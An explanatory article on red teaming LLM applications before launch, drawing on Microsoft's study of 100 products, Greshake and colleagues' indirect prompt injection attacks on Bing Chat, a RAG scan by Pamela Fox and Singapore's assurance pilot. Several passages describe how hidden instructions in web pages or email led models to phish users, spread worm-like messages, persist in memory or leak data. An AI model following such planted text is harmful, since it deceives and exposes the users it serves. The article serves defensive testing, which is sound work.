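# Red teaming LLM applications before launch: who does it, what it finds and why builders are surprised

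## What an LLM application is and how one is tested before launch

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Most people use one through a product, such as a customer-service chatbot, a coding helper or a search engine that answers in full sentences. Such a product is an LLM application, and the organisation that makes or deploys it is its builder. A growing number of builders use red teaming before launch, which means asking people to look for ways to make the application fail, including those an attacker might exploit and those an ordinary user might run into by accident. The name and much of the method come from information security, where a red team simulates attacks on an organisation's defences.

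In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain their work at Microsoft using the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email inbox. A scammer can attack it without logging in to anything, by sending the user a message that contains hidden instructions. The assistant processes the message along with the rest of the mail and includes a malicious link in its summary. If the user clicks the link, it may install malware or steal private data.

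### The parts of an application

Suppose the user asks what emails came in overnight. The application checks the user's account to determine whose mailbox it may open, and an input filter screens the request. The application then retrieves the night's messages and adds them to the model's input. That input begins with the system prompt, the builder's standing instructions to the model, which users normally never see. The model receives all of this as one continuous text and produces a reply. An output filter checks the reply for things like personal identifiers or harmful content, and the user sees whatever passes.

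Some assistants also have tools, which are functions such as sending a message or opening a web page. The model can then reply with a request to use a tool, and the application carries it out. An LLM application that works this way is called an agent.

The builder often owns only some of these parts. Many builders rent the model from another company and reach it over the internet. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) warns that even a well-tested and secure outside model does not guarantee the security of the system around it, so testers should attack the system as a whole. An end-to-end test covers the whole application as users meet it. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), makes a good case for also examining what happens inside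 the application. An application can give the right answer after retrieving the wrong documents, and a tester who looked only at the answer would not notice.

The same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare a creative writing assistant with a tool that summarises patient records, where a mistake can do far more damage. The plainest version of the email assistant can only put text on the user's screen, so the worst that hidden instructions can do directly is spoil the summary. If the assistant also has a tool for sending mail, the same instructions could make it forward last month's invoices to a stranger. Both versions use the same model, so a test of the model alone would return the same result for each.

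The risks also depend on who can send text to the model. In its example of a medical chatbot, IMDA suggests that data leakage and hostile prompts may be lesser concerns because the chatbot is internal. That is reasonable if only staff can write to the system, but it would be a bad mistake to assume the same of the email assistant, because anyone who knows an employee's email address can send it text, even though only employees use it.

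### Hidden instructions, and why they work

In a direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types a message meant to override the builder's instructions, perhaps to make the assistant reveal its system prompt. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker's instructions sit in content that the application processes, such as a web page or the scammer's email. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block, such as practical help with a crime. Any of these attacks might lead to data exfiltration, in which private data reaches someone who should not have it.

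The labels "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" overlap. The Japan AI Safety Institute illustrates direct prompt injection with a user who gets around a ban on writing phishing emails, which many people would call a jailbreak. It is more useful for a builder to ask who gets hurt. A user who jailbreaks the email assistant mostly gets text that he asked for. But if the assistant follows a stranger's instructions, its user may lose the contents of the mailbox without having done anything unusual.

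In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C uses an older weakness, SQL injection, to explain why an assistant would follow a stranger's instructions. SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a field on a web page, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

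A language model has no such separation. It receives one sequence of tokens (the small pieces into which it divides text) and predicts the next. That sequence contains both the builder's instruction to summarise the mail and the scammer's sentence. Developers try to restore the distinction by marking outside content as data, training models to give priority to the builder's instructions, or running a detector over incoming text. David C regards all of these as overlays on a technology that does not itself distinguish instructions from data, and thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He is particularly wary of filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase. The Japan AI Safety Institute points out that a filter that searches text for forbidden words can also miss the same words inside an image.

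This argument is based on how models work and does not show how often an attack will succeed against a given product. Training and filtering may stop most attacks, but they cannot give the builder the kind of guarantee that a parameterised query gives. David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with authority that someone with less authority can trick into using it on their behalf. The builder should then assume that the trick will sometimes work and limit what it can achieve. From a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, he takes the rule that a model handling a party's content should have no more privileges than that party. This is a version of least privilege, the old security principle of giving a system only the access and powers its task needs.

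Under this rule, while a stranger's message is in the model's input, the email assistant may do only what the builder would let a stranger do, so it should not send mail or open files. The rule is simple, but it makes the product harder to sell because much of what people want from an email agent is for it to act on incoming mail. Builders who relax the rule rely on the model and the filters to stop attacks, and they use red teaming to find out whether that is wise.

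### Red teaming and its neighbours

Builders have other ways to test, and the names get mixed up.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs; IMDA likens it to an exam. For the email assistant, it might contain two hundred messages with hidden instructions of familiar kinds. The builder can rerun it after every change and compare versions. But it covers only failures that someone has thought of, and it suits single exchanges better than long conversations. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* notes that developers can patch or train a model against a public benchmark, so although a low score reveals weaknesses, a full score does not show that the model is secure.

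Rare failures are also hard to detect. If one prompt in 10,000 fails, testers need about 92,000 independent prompts to have a 99.99% chance of seeing at least one failure. IMDA estimates that this level of confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts for each category of risk, but that many prompts would give only about a 63% chance.

A red teamer watches how the application responds and changes the next attempt accordingly, which finds problems that no fixed list of tests contains. One successful attack proves that a failure is possible. NVIDIA says the aim is to explore, not to quantify security. If every attack fails, the builder learns only that these testers did not get in with the time and methods they had. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns against concluding that real attackers will fail too. Attack success rates also need careful interpretation because they can count attempts, sessions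 or target behaviours.

People in the field disagree about what counts as LLM red teaming. NVIDIA lists "manual" among its defining features, based on interviews with dozens of practitioners, while IMDA and the Japan AI Safety Institute both include attacks that software generates. The interviews describe how people worked when the practice was new, so they are weak grounds for excluding automation now. A more practical distinction is between security red teaming, which targets things like confidential data and control of the system, and content red teaming, which targets offensive, biased or unsafe output. A builder who orders "a red team" without specifying which kind may get a thorough report on offensive language that doesn't cover security risks, such as the application's access to a mailbox.

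Penetration testing is an established security service in which specialists try to break into software and networks. A penetration tester would check whether one user of the email assistant can open another's mailbox, or whether a server exposes its passwords. Those checks are still necessary, but the assistant can pass them all and the scammer's message can still work, because the message arrives by the normal route and every component handles it as designed. NeuralTrust (2026) argues that traditional penetration testing was never meant for systems that retrieve outside data and call tools. NeuralTrust sells AI security, so it has an interest in making this claim, but the email example supports it.

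In a bug bounty, a company pays members of the public for flaws they report. In March 2026, OpenAI opened one for safety problems in its products, including attacks in which outside text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive information (OpenAI, 2026). A bounty brings in far more people than a company could hire, and they test the product as it actually runs. But bounties usually cover products already on sale, so the findings come late for a launch decision. If few reports come in, the product may be sound, or the reward may have been too small to attract skilled testers.

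### Who does the testing

In-house teams get the most access. They can read the source code, system prompt and logs, and talk to the engineers. They may also have influence; NVIDIA says it postpones the release of a model that falls short in its risk assessment. But in-house testers are less independent, because they share an employer and a launch date with the product manager. One partial remedy is to have other people fix the problems that testers find, so that testers don't judge their own fixes. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to deal with them.

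Builders who lack the skills to red team their own application usually hire a specialist firm. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises a contract that covers confidentiality, security measures and audits, forbids subcontracting, and states who is liable if the testing itself breaks something. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, includes criteria for choosing a vendor among the guides on its *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page. A hired firm sees only what the client agrees to show it, and the prospect of repeat work gives it a reason to please the client.

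How far that compromises the firm depends on the terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes some terms from its contracts with outside assessors of its models, whose work the company distinguishes from red teaming proper. Payment never depends on the results, and some assessors decline it. However, assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy before approving it. The contract excerpts treat the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential. An assessor on these terms is free to reach an unwelcome conclusion but needs OpenAI's written permission to make it public before launch.

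Government institutes don't sell products or depend on client fees. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The UK institute says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it aims to inform governments about AI's risks and to help leading developers strengthen their systems. It can get deeper access than most firms can expect. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave it unreleased prototypes of safeguards, model versions without certain guardrails, and the option of having individual defences switched off during tests.

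All of this testing depends on the company's consent. techUK (2024), a trade association, stressed that the British institute was not a regulator and did not intend its evaluations to certify models as "safe" or "unsafe". Testing was still voluntary in the summer of 2026. In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a regulator with the power to compel access for testing, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The minister responsible has defended the voluntary system without ruling out a law, as reported in eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. More important for ordinary builders, the institutes work with the developers of the most advanced models, so they are unlikely to test a mid-sized company's email assistant.

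Paid public crowds have the least access, usually the same as any customer's. The builder's staff don't direct them, and being paid for success gives them a good incentive. But the company's rules influence what they work on. OpenAI's public safety programme excludes jailbreaks, though the company occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms. The programme accepts a hijacking attack only if it works at least half the time. This threshold filters out flukes, but it also excludes an email that hijacks one assistant in ten, and a scammer who sends that email to a thousand users can expect about a hundred victims.

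### An engagement in order

Published procedures vary in length, but the order of the decisions is much the same in all of them. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, describes four steps and says there is no single formula. OWASP's manual has eight phases, and the Japanese guide has fifteen steps.

**Choosing the harms.** Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting with what could go wrong for someone in the real world and working backwards to how an attacker might cause it, rather than starting with a list of known attacks. For the email assistant, the list of harms might start with private mail reaching an outsider and a user clicking on a planted link. It should also include a failure that involves no attacker, such as a summary that leaves out the one important message. IMDA recommends that the builder write down the common uses, check which risks apply to each, and keep those that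 are material, for instance because they threaten someone's safety or break the law. Engineers can explain what an attack would do to the system, but someone from the business is needed to judge how much damage a leaked mailbox would do.

The builder and the testers agree on how much access the testers will have. In black-box testing, the testers know nothing about the inside of the system, which comes closest to an outside attacker's position. In white-box testing, they have the design and internal details, so they can tailor attacks to particular defences and check more of them in the same time. Grey-box testing lies in between. A builder who rents the model can usually offer only black-box testing of the model, even if it gives testers more access to the rest of the application. Results from testing with deep access are harder to interpret, because some of the flaws found would be very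 hard for a real attacker to reach.

The parties also choose whether to test the live service or a staging copy. Testing the live service gives the most accurate results but may slow it down or break it for real customers. A staging copy is safer, but its results may differ. Before testing starts, the Japan AI Safety Institute wants the parties to agree on when to stop, whom to call if something fails, and how to tell the exercise from a real attack that occurs around the same time.

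**Mapping where untrusted content enters.** The testers use the system diagrams to trace how information reaches the model. For the email assistant, the obvious way in is the body of a message, but subject lines, sender names, attachments, images, calendar invitations and any web page the assistant opens may be others. Then the testers trace where the model's output goes. Text on a screen can mislead a reader, but output that another program runs as a command can damage the whole system. Add-ons with more privileges than they need deserve special attention. By the end, the team should know which routes to attack because they lead from a stranger's text to one of the chosen harms.

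The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide divides an attack into three steps. Hostile content has to get past any input filters, the model has to produce harmful output, and that output has to get past later checks and do damage. Automated tools are good at testing the second step. Used alone, they measure the risk of a prompt but reveal little about the application, so the guide recommends also testing the complete system manually.

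The team must decide before testing what counts as success. The client may accept evidence that a leak is possible, or may want to see a test message leave the mailbox. Because a model can respond differently to the same input, the team also decides how many times to repeat each attack, and keeps logs. Testers who spend their days prompting the model for abusive or violent content also need some protection, and IMDA suggests limits on exposure and a support network.

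Testers should report an urgent and serious flaw immediately. They describe their other findings in a written report, which records the conditions of each attack, how they got in, why they judged it a success, and whether the operator's staff noticed. Testers can easily forget to record whether staff noticed, but this helps the builder judge how long a real intrusion might go on. In the Japanese scheme, the product's managers then write a second report that explains the business consequences of the technical findings and proposes remedies. Access to both reports should be restricted because attackers could use them as a guide.

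**Fixing and retesting.** The builder decides what to repair now, what to contain temporarily, and what to redesign. For the email assistant, a quick fix might be a filter that catches the reported message. A lasting fix would remove the model's access to the sending tool whenever its context contains outside mail, so that tricking the model would achieve little. Retesting begins with the recorded attacks. According to NeuralTrust, a contributor to the OWASP manual, builders following the manual keep successful attacks as regression tests and rerun them after later changes. This is worth doing, but a filter written for one message will pass a test that repeats it. Only a new attack by someone who knows about the filter can show whether it stops other messages.

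All this takes time, and the Japan AI Safety Institute tells teams to allow for it in their schedules. But under its procedure, the red team disbands once management has approved the improvement plan, and another round follows only "if necessary". A builder who follows this procedure should decide in advance who will attack the repaired version and whether the launch will wait for that test.

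## Microsoft's tests of 100 products, 2018 to 2024

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, four years before ChatGPT came out. At first the team looked for ordinary security flaws and attacked classical machine learning systems, which are trained for one narrow job such as recognising a phishing page. Its main method was the evasion attack, which means altering an input slightly so that the system misclassifies it. In SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, the team's founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, gives the example of researchers who fooled an image recognition system into taking a panda for a gibbon. He says people in industry dismissed the result because they thought their own systems were different.

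In 2022 the team got early access to GPT-4, the OpenAI model that Microsoft would soon build into its products. Siva Kumar writes that the team's tools, procedures and list of known failures no longer worked, and that it had to start again. The team was used to imitating skilled hackers and hostile states, but now it also had to imagine attackers such as children who enjoy making a chatbot swear.

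### Bing Chat

In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that used web search and GPT-4 to answer questions. According to Microsoft, dozens of its security and responsible-AI experts spent hundreds of hours testing it before launch. Other staff had already red teamed GPT-4 by itself. These experts tested the whole search product, acting as both ordinary users and attackers. A researcher who helped measure the chatbot's harms said in a Microsoft interview that existing methods had to be expanded to cover open-ended, changing conversations.

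After the chatbot's first week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions it could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone the company had not intended. Some people had talked to it for two hours. Microsoft had not fully envisioned people using a search engine for social entertainment. Soon afterwards, it limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. The limit was crude, but it suited a failure that depended on conversation length, and Microsoft could apply it without knowing why the model misbehaved.

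Fortune (2023) reported that an earlier version of Bing Chat told a user in India called Gupta "You are irrelevant and doomed", months before a journalist had a similarly unsettling exchange with the chatbot. Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* links to a forum complaint from a user in India dated 23 November 2022, more than two months before the launch. This makes it hard to accept the claim by Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that things like the journalist's exchange "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Testers could have had a long conversation with the chatbot, since that needs no special equipment or skill. But they would first have had to expect that customers would want one, and someone would have had to pass the complaint on to them.

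### Instructions from a web page

A second surprise came from researchers outside the company. Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, and Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, used a direct injection to make Bing Chat reveal its system prompt. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that everyone had so far assumed, as in these cases, that the attacker was the person typing. They asked what would happen if the instructions came from someone else.

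Bing Chat's defences reflected the old assumption that attacks come from the user. The application ended the session when a user typed in a jailbreak, but the model obeyed similar text when it came from a web page, because the builders had put safeguards only on the chat box.

The researchers built mock applications on OpenAI's models, with tools for searching, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and storing notes. They used only prepared content, so no real system was at risk. In one test, an email with hidden instructions made the assistant send the same instructions to the user's contacts, which is how a computer worm spreads. In another, the assistant saved the instructions in its long-term memory. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the earlier conversation, which reactivated the attack.

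Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say* reports that the team got access to Bing Chat only after posting the first version of the paper. Microsoft's Edge browser had an optional sidebar in which the chatbot could read the page the user had open. The researchers put invisible text on their own page and chatted as an ordinary user would. The chatbot tried to find out the user's name, recommended fraudulent links and gave false summaries of search results. In one session, a researcher posing as a user claimed to be a journalist, and the chatbot asked whether they published under their real name. The hidden text had given the chatbot a goal but had not specified how to persuade the user.

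The demonstration was public by 1 March 2023, when Willison (2023) linked to it in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*. The demonstration was the first published work on indirect prompt injection, and it included a product that people were using. The researchers did not measure how often the attacks worked. They thought success rates would be difficult to define in open-ended conversations, but noted that many attacks worked on the first draft, even with spelling mistakes. Injection against GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, worked in small examples but much less well in larger programs. The researchers kept their test pages off the public web, so they did not show that Bing's search would have found and used a planted page. But builders had left this route unguarded because they assumed attackers would come through the chat box, and a few successes were enough to refute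 that assumption.

Microsoft told Vice that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge and that it was taking action. According to Greshake, Microsoft temporarily stopped Bing Chat from reading pages on GitHub's free hosting service, but an attacker could get around the block by using any other website. Microsoft mentions prompt injection only in general terms when it describes its tests before launch. Its testers may have missed attacks through web pages, or they may have reported them before Microsoft launched the product anyway.

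### The record to October 2024

Applications soon made up most of the red team's work. Bullwinkel, Minnich and their co-authors count over 80 operations on more than 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that 45% of the products were apps and features, 16% were plugins (add-ons that extend an application) and 15% were copilots (Microsoft's name for its built-in assistants), so about three quarters were applications or parts of applications. The other 24% were models.

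DIGIT, citing Microsoft's reporting, reports 67 operations in 2024. If that figure and the total since 2021 count the same thing, well over half of the operations took place in the last ten months of the record. The early operations dealt mainly with application security, and a growing share later looked for offensive, biased or dangerous content.

The team describes every finding in the same terms, so that a leaked password and a cruel reply can go into one system of records:

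- **System:** the model or application under test.
- **Actor:** the person the testers are imitating, who may be a criminal or a customer with no bad intentions.
- **Technique:** the method used, filed where possible under MITRE ATT&CK or MITRE ATLAS, two public catalogues of attacks on computer systems and on machine learning.
- **Weakness:** the fault that let the attack work.
- **Impact:** the harm that could follow.

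For the email assistant, the actor is a scammer, the technique is indirect prompt injection, the weakness is that the model has trouble telling instructions from data, and the impact might be stolen files. Separating the weakness from the impact is the most useful part. A product manager cares about the stolen files, but an engineer can only repair the weakness. Several weaknesses may lead to the same impact, so a team that repairs only the first one it finds may leave the files just as easy to steal.

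Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five operations this way.

| Product | Actor | Weakness | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads images and text | Hostile user | Insufficient safety training | Help with illegal activity |
| Advanced language model | Scammer | Insufficient safety training | A victim loses money or has their identity stolen |
| Chatbot | User in distress | Improper safety training | Harm to the user's mental health |
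| Image generator | Average user | Bias in the model | Pictures that reinforce gender stereotypes |
| Video-processing application | Hostile user | Outdated conventional component | Access to internal systems |

Most of the products tested were applications, but four of the five weaknesses are in a model, so these cases are not a representative sample.

The first model usually refused when testers typed a request for illegal content, but often complied when the instructions were inside a picture. Its safety training had evidently not carried over from text to images. But Phi-3.5, a Microsoft language model, had safety training only in English, and the team found that this training carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Such results are hard to predict, which is a good reason to test each kind of input a product accepts.

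In the scam case, testers connected a jailbroken model to ordinary speech software to build a system that could try to talk someone into a scam. They did not measure how many people it would fool. For the image generator, they requested everyday scenes without specifying anyone's gender, generated 50 images per request and labelled the people by hand. This is the only one of the five cases with a stated sample size, but the paper prints four pictures and gives no totals.

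### An old flaw in a new product

The testers got into the video application through an outdated version of FFmpeg, a free program that many services use to convert video, rather than through the application's generative model. That version allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a company's server to send requests on their behalf. The server can often reach internal systems that outsiders cannot, so someone who uploaded a malicious video file might have reached those systems and gained privileges that no customer should have.

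The builder updated FFmpeg, which removed the known flaw. It also moved FFmpeg into an isolated environment with no network access, which limits what an attacker could do with the next flaw. This is the only one of the five cases for which Bullwinkel and colleagues report a repair. No one can offer as satisfactory a repair for hidden instructions in an email.

No test of the model would have found this problem. A content red team would have missed it too, because the application could have produced polite output while an attacker explored the company's network.

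The team also found more conventional faults. BlueHat India's *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications* (2024), the abstract of a conference talk about the team's work, gives traditional security failures "top billing" over prompt injection and mentions login credentials left in a Copilot's source code. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite outside research by Weiss and others, who found that an eavesdropper could use token lengths to reconstruct encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. Safety training could not have prevented this, because the fault was in how the data travelled.

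An LLM application is mostly conventional software, so it unsurprisingly has conventional faults. Siva Kumar writes in SC Media that traditional exploits "still rule", but neither he nor his colleagues publish a count of findings by type, so it is hard to say how common these faults are.

### A user in distress

In the chatbot case, the testers held long conversations while posing as people who had lost a loved one, wanted advice about their mental health or intended to harm themselves. Even without an attacker, the chatbot could respond in a way that made things worse.

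Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful reply to an innocent user is probably worse than the same reply to someone who worked hard to extract it, even though most safety research studies deliberate attacks. They are surely right, because a person who jailbreaks a chatbot knows that something odd is going on, whereas a person in distress may take the answer as advice. A filter that looks for known tricks won't help the innocent user either, because their messages don't contain any.

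Such users are also a normal part of the audience. People ask about their own symptoms in nearly one in five health-related Copilot conversations, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026).

Testers have more trouble deciding what counts as a failure here than when a file is stolen, because reasonable people can disagree about the best thing to say to someone who is grieving. When the study came out in January 2025, the red team was still writing guidelines for this with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines set out the scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky behaviour, and grade the possible harm to the user by severity. The study does not report how well any chatbot did.

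The team's form allows for innocent users, but much of its vocabulary comes from the study of criminals, so it fits this case awkwardly. It lists the tactic as "defense evasion", a term from the catalogues of attacks, although a person in distress is not trying to evade anything.

### Simple attacks and partial repairs

Microsoft's testers found that attacks written by hand often worked as well as the gradient-based attacks used in much academic research, and sometimes better. In a gradient-based attack, software calculates how small changes to an input would shift the model's output, and repeats the calculation until it finds an input that produces what the attacker wants. This takes a lot of computing and usually requires full access to the model, which most commercial products don't allow.

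The model is only one component of an application, and an attacker can combine its weaknesses with those of the software around it. In one operation, the testers used a chain of handwritten prompt injections to make an application run code that took private user data. BlueHat India describes a Copilot connected to a live company database, where a simple jailbreak could have deleted tables.

Some evidence suggests that real attackers also prefer simple methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an analysis by Apruzzese and others of 100 phishing pages that got past a machine-learning detector with tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos. Siva Kumar's team searched Reddit, Discord, 4chan and other places where people trade jailbreaks. They found handwritten jailbreaks everywhere and no sign of the machine-generated strings that researchers have studied intensively.

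This evidence is incomplete, because a well-funded attacker with a working method has good reason not to post it on Reddit. The team also hasn't published a comparison of simple and sophisticated attacks on the same products. The evidence therefore doesn't show that sophisticated attacks are unimportant. Still, it makes sense for a builder with a small budget to try simple attacks first, because many more people can carry them out.

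In the team's experience, larger models were easier to jailbreak, though one might expect a more capable model to be better at recognising a trick. This is apparently because larger models are better at following instructions, including bad ones.

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude, as David C does, that repairs lower the risk without removing it. Builders should assume that a model given untrusted text may produce any output, including any private information in its input. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. The realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. Microsoft tried this with its Phi-3 models by repeatedly attacking and repairing them.

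A fix can also move the problem elsewhere. According to BlueHat India, when developers tried to stop one facial recognition model from attending to faces, it attended more to clothing. A team that tested only for the original fault would have concluded that the fix had worked.

The study still ends hopefully, comparing prompt injection to buffer overflows, an old flaw in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than will fit. Software makers never eliminated buffer overflows, but layers of protection and safer design now prevent most of the damage. The authors expect the same for prompt injection. That may be too optimistic, because programmers can check whether data fits into a piece of memory, but if David C is right, they have no comparable check for a language model.

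### A company reporting on itself

All of this comes from a Microsoft team describing Microsoft's own products. The paper doesn't report how many of the 100 products had a serious flaw, how many flaws the product teams fixed, or whether any finding delayed a launch. It also gives no attack success rates and relies on words like "often" and "usually", so a reader cannot tell whether "often" means a third of attempts or nine in ten.

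Microsoft has decent reasons for withholding some of this information, since a list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. But it could report how many old flaws it found in products it has since repaired without naming anyone, and it has an interest in showing that its testers find interesting problems and its products do well enough. The most believable parts of the account are those that reflect badly on Microsoft, such as the credentials in the source code.

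The sample is also unusual because the red team tests Microsoft's highest-risk systems before deployment, according to the company's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* filing. The team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, while Microsoft put nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features through some form of review before release in the year to June 2026. The periods overlap only partly, but the red team clearly doesn't test most products. Lessons from flagship copilots may not apply to the minor features it leaves out.

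Microsoft has since become more open about what its own staff cannot cover. In July 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* acknowledged that finding many of the most serious failures takes specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge that no single internal team can fully replicate. Microsoft was announcing a programme of outside collaboration, so it had a reason to stress the need for one. Still, the admission is notable because the company's red team already includes fluent speakers of 17 languages.

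Publishing more numbers would help only if the metrics were valid. Microsoft's researchers have found what the company calls significant validity gaps in common red-teaming metrics and in the practice of having one model grade another. The red team had run into this problem with PyRIT, its free software for automating attacks. PyRIT saved close to 160 hours of manual work in one example, but the component that scored the replies frequently broke when the testers were looking for harmful content.

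### One application, three models

A small experiment from August 2025 gives the kind of figures the study lacks. In *Red-teaming a RAG app*, Fox (2025) tested a sample application that answers questions about the products of a fictional outdoor shop. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which an application looks things up for the model, as the email assistant does. Pamela Fox works at Microsoft and used a Microsoft tool built partly on PyRIT, so this is not an independent check on the company, but she published her counts and said what she had expected.

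The tool generated harmful requests, disguised them in various ways, sent them to the application and had a model judge the replies. Fox changed only the model that wrote the application's answers. The share of attacks that succeeded was 0% for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, 2% for Meta's llama3.1:8b and 12.5% for hermes3:3b, a small model described as "neutrally-aligned".

The first result did not surprise Fox, who had expected the Llama model to be easier to attack because it was much smaller and ran locally. She credits Meta's safety training for its good score. She chose Hermes because she suspected it would do badly. Hermes was also the smaller of the two local models, so its result goes against the Microsoft team's rule that smaller models are safer, and how a model was trained may matter more than its size.

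The figures are rough. Hermes failed on 7 of 56 attacks, and if those attacks were a random sample, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 24%. If the other scans were the same size, the difference between 0% and 2% is a single attack. Microsoft's cloud service also ran a content filter around the OpenAI model, which blocked many of the attacks. Fox expected the model to score 0% without the filter but did not test this. Her comparison of Llama and Hermes, which she ran without that filter, is better evidence that the model makes a difference.

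Of the seven successful attacks on Hermes, five came from the 16 attempts that concerned self-harm. None of the 16 attacks that sought hateful or unfair content succeeded. A builder whose customers might include people in distress would miss this difference by looking only at the average success rate of 12.5%. The more elaborate disguises succeeded in 3 of 16 attempts, compared with 2 of 24 for the simplest. This is contrary to the Microsoft team's experience, but with so few successes it could easily be chance.

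The definition of "success" was also generous. Asked how to make a weapon, Hermes recommended a GPS device from the shop's catalogue, then said it was unsuitable. The judging model counted this as a successful attack because the application had attempted an answer. Nobody could build a weapon from that reply, though a screenshot of it could embarrass a shop. Fox had wondered whether the retrieved product details might weaken a model's safeguards. Afterwards, she was struck by how far Hermes went to include the shop's products in its harmful answers.

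The scan covered hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content. It did not test for hidden instructions in the product database or for leaks of private data, so even the model with a perfect score might have failed against the attacks Greshake's team used on Bing Chat. Fox would run a much more comprehensive scan before putting a new model into production. If she had to use Hermes, she would add a filter and test it again.

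## Singapore pairs companies with outside testers, from February 2025

A bank or an airport that builds a chatbot is unlikely to have a red team like Microsoft's. In February 2025, IMDA and its nonprofit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to see how outside firms could test such applications. By May they had paired 17 builders, including banks, a hospital, an airport operator and a drug company, with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of these organisations were in Singapore, and the rest were from eight other places, including Taiwan, Germany and the United States.

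According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application, and had to test the application as well as its model. Proofs of concept did not qualify. Singapore also hoped the pilot would help a market for outside testing grow, according to *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, an announcement from its digital ministry, MDDI. The organisers therefore had some interest in finding that such testing is worth paying for.

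Nine of the 17 applications were already in full use, seven were in beta or open to a limited group, and one was still in testing. Strictly speaking, only that one was tested before launch, though another seven were tested before general release. The methods carry over well enough to testing before launch. The airport's and hospital's testers, for instance, worked on staging copies, as they might have before a launch. But the pilot can't show whether a company would delay a launch because of what outsiders found.

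### What the builders wanted to know

Each builder named the risks that mattered most to it. Builders named inaccuracy for 15 applications, breaches of industry rules or company policy and harmful content for nine each, and security and improper disclosure of data for only three each.

This is more reasonable than it looks, given what the applications did. Fifteen summarised text and 13 retrieved documents, while only three used a model to direct an agent. Twelve were for staff only. An application that only shows text to an employee does harm mostly by giving wrong information. The ranking would be a poor guide for the email assistant, though, because strangers can write to it.

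CheckMate, which runs a service for checking possible scams, was one builder that did worry about attackers. A scammer would want such a service to label a fraudulent message as authentic. The testing firm Advai attacked the service, and its testers could refine their attacks because they knew how each step of the application passed its work to the next.

Testers red teamed seven of the 17 applications. They used simulated customers for ten, test data made for the specific product for nine, and standard benchmarks for five. The pilot therefore consisted mostly of ordinary testing, with some red teaming.

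Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases, because the participants had spent much of their time deciding what to test. Even if 300 cases produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. Many of the engagements took 50 to 100 hours of work, spread over two to four weeks. A mid-sized company can afford that, but it gives testers very little time to understand an unfamiliar product and then attack it.

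### The airport's chatbot

AskMax answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport at Singapore's Changi Airport. It has an input filter, a store of curated airport information, a model that writes the reply and a final check on the output. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes tests by two firms, PRISM Eval of Paris and Guardrails AI of San Francisco.

PRISM Eval's software sent about 27,000 hostile prompts to a copy of the chatbot and refined its attempts as it went. The prompts covered six kinds of harm, such as hate, illegal activity and disinformation. A model scored each reply on a scale from −2, for a complete refusal, to +4, for detailed harmful information. A score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. PRISM Eval reported how many steps its software needed, on average, to get an unwanted reply.

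There is no accepted standard for how many steps are enough for a public chatbot, so the airport had to judge the result by its own expectations. PRISM Eval also compared AskMax with models on its own leaderboard, but those models have no airport filters or document store, so a difference in score is hard to interpret. The firm had built its tool largely for testing models, and the participants concluded that future tests would need more attacks adapted to complete applications.

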